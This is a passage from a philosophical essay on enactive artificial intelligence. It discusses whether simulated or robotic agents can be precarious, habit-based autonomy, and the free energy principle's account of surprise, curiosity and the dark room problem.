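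If enactivists take this objection too far, it also rules out their own examples. Froese and Ziemke's first design principle for enactive machines requires a system to generate its own identity only "at some level of description". Guckelsberger and Salge point out that most of the examples Froese and Ziemke discuss are simulations of biochemical processes. In such a simulation, a membrane might consist of many simulated particles that decay and that a simulated metabolism has to replace. If replacement is too slow, gaps open and the contents leak out. The code contains no separate rule for the cell's death that someone could delete.

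The simulated cell seems an improvement on the energy variable. Whether it is enough depends on whether precariousness is a property of a system's organisation or of its matter. On the first view, the simulated cell really does fall apart, at the level where it exists. Those who hold the second view will reply that the computer's memory is as intact after the cell falls apart as it was before, and that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. The simulation can't settle this, because both sides agree about everything that happens in it.

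A physical robot that had to maintain its own body would avoid the dispute. Guckelsberger and colleagues say their theory still faces the engineering challenge of building an agent that can counteract its own precarious existence.

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) assess present systems by asking whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and, separately, whether the criteria for success come from the agent. Ordinary supervised learning fails both tests, because people supply the labels that define success. Rafiee and Sutton consider reinforcement learning closer to the enactive view, but say that key elements remain absent or weakly developed. An agent maximising empowerment passes the first test, because it can work out from its own experience how well it is doing. It passes the second only if it meets Guckelsberger and Salge's condition that its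 existence already depends on the result.

#### Habits instead of metabolism

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein and colleagues propose sensorimotor autonomy as a way to get criteria of this second kind without a metabolism. It relies on self-sustaining habits, which could be at risk in a robot even if its body were not.

The proposal makes such agents easier to build, but it faces a version of the same objection. An engineer would probably make a robot's unused habits fade by programming the connections behind them to weaken with time. Someone could delete that instruction too, and the habits would then last without practice. The enactivist can answer that human habits also fade because of facts about the nervous system that might have been different, and that a habit is precarious as long as it actually depends on performance. That is a reasonable answer, but it is also a reason to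 grant more readily that the animal with the energy variable has something to lose, since it actually depends on reaching food.

Habits are an odd foundation for curiosity. A norm that favours keeping a pattern going gives an agent a reason to repeat itself, but it doesn't obviously give it a reason to try something that no habit covers, which is the purpose of curiosity. Exploring could itself become a habit, as it seems to in some people. The agent would then have a standard that favoured new things, but that standard wouldn't distinguish the new things worth exploring from the rest.

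### The dispute over free energy

Some researchers hope to describe precariousness and curiosity with the same mathematics. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the fact that an organism survives only in a small range of conditions. The surprise of an observation $o$ is $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of $o$ under the organism's model of its usual life. For a person, a body temperature with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. An organism that keeps its surprise low over time stays in the conditions it can survive.

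Surprise is hard to calculate directly, so the principle uses a quantity that can never be smaller:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big) - \ln p(o)\ \ge\ -\ln p(o).$$

Here $q(s)$ is the organism's current guess about the hidden causes $s$ of what it observes, and the first term measures how far this guess is from the best one. The organism can lower $F$ by improving its guess, or by acting to bring about observations it expects, as a person does by shivering.

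Guckelsberger and colleagues report that Friston and Micah Allen regard an agent that minimises free energy as enactive, with both autonomy and adaptivity. Guckelsberger and colleagues are unsure whether the principle provides the kind of values an agent needs to make sense of its world. Their doubt is reasonable, because the formula takes the expected conditions as given and includes no account of what makes them good for the organism. Evolution set a person's expected temperature, but an engineer would have to specify a robot's.

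Curiosity is also a problem here, because an agent that wants to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark room and stay there. The usual reply is that an animal expects to be fed, so hunger would soon surprise it and drive it out. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a version of the problem that this reply doesn't answer, in which the room contains all the water, food and shelter the occupant needs. One could add that animals expect to explore and are surprised when they don't, but this assumes curiosity instead of explaining it. White looks for an answer in enactivism in *Seeking Uncertainty*, a thesis on the related theory that brains constantly predict their own input. He draws on developmental psychology and robotics to argue for an "enactive curiosity" that would remove the dark room problem.

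*The Problem of Meaning* considers two arguments that the free energy principle is incompatible with enactivism. The first is that an organism's history changes what it needs and how it learns, while a system that minimises free energy doesn't depend on its past in this way. The second is that minimising free energy doesn't capture what enactivists call interactional asymmetry. A leaf and the wind affect each other, but a bird also adjusts how the wind affects it. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that it is too early to call the two approaches incompatible. They think that enactivism can explain why anything matters to an agent, which the principle can't do alone, and that the principle offers the formal models of autonomy and adaptivity that enactivism lacks.

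This position is more modest than it may seem, because modelling autonomy is different from having it. If the principle described a cell's self-maintenance perfectly, engineers could run the description on a computer, and the argument about simulated membranes would start again. A good model might still help them work out what a physical machine would have to do to keep itself in existence.
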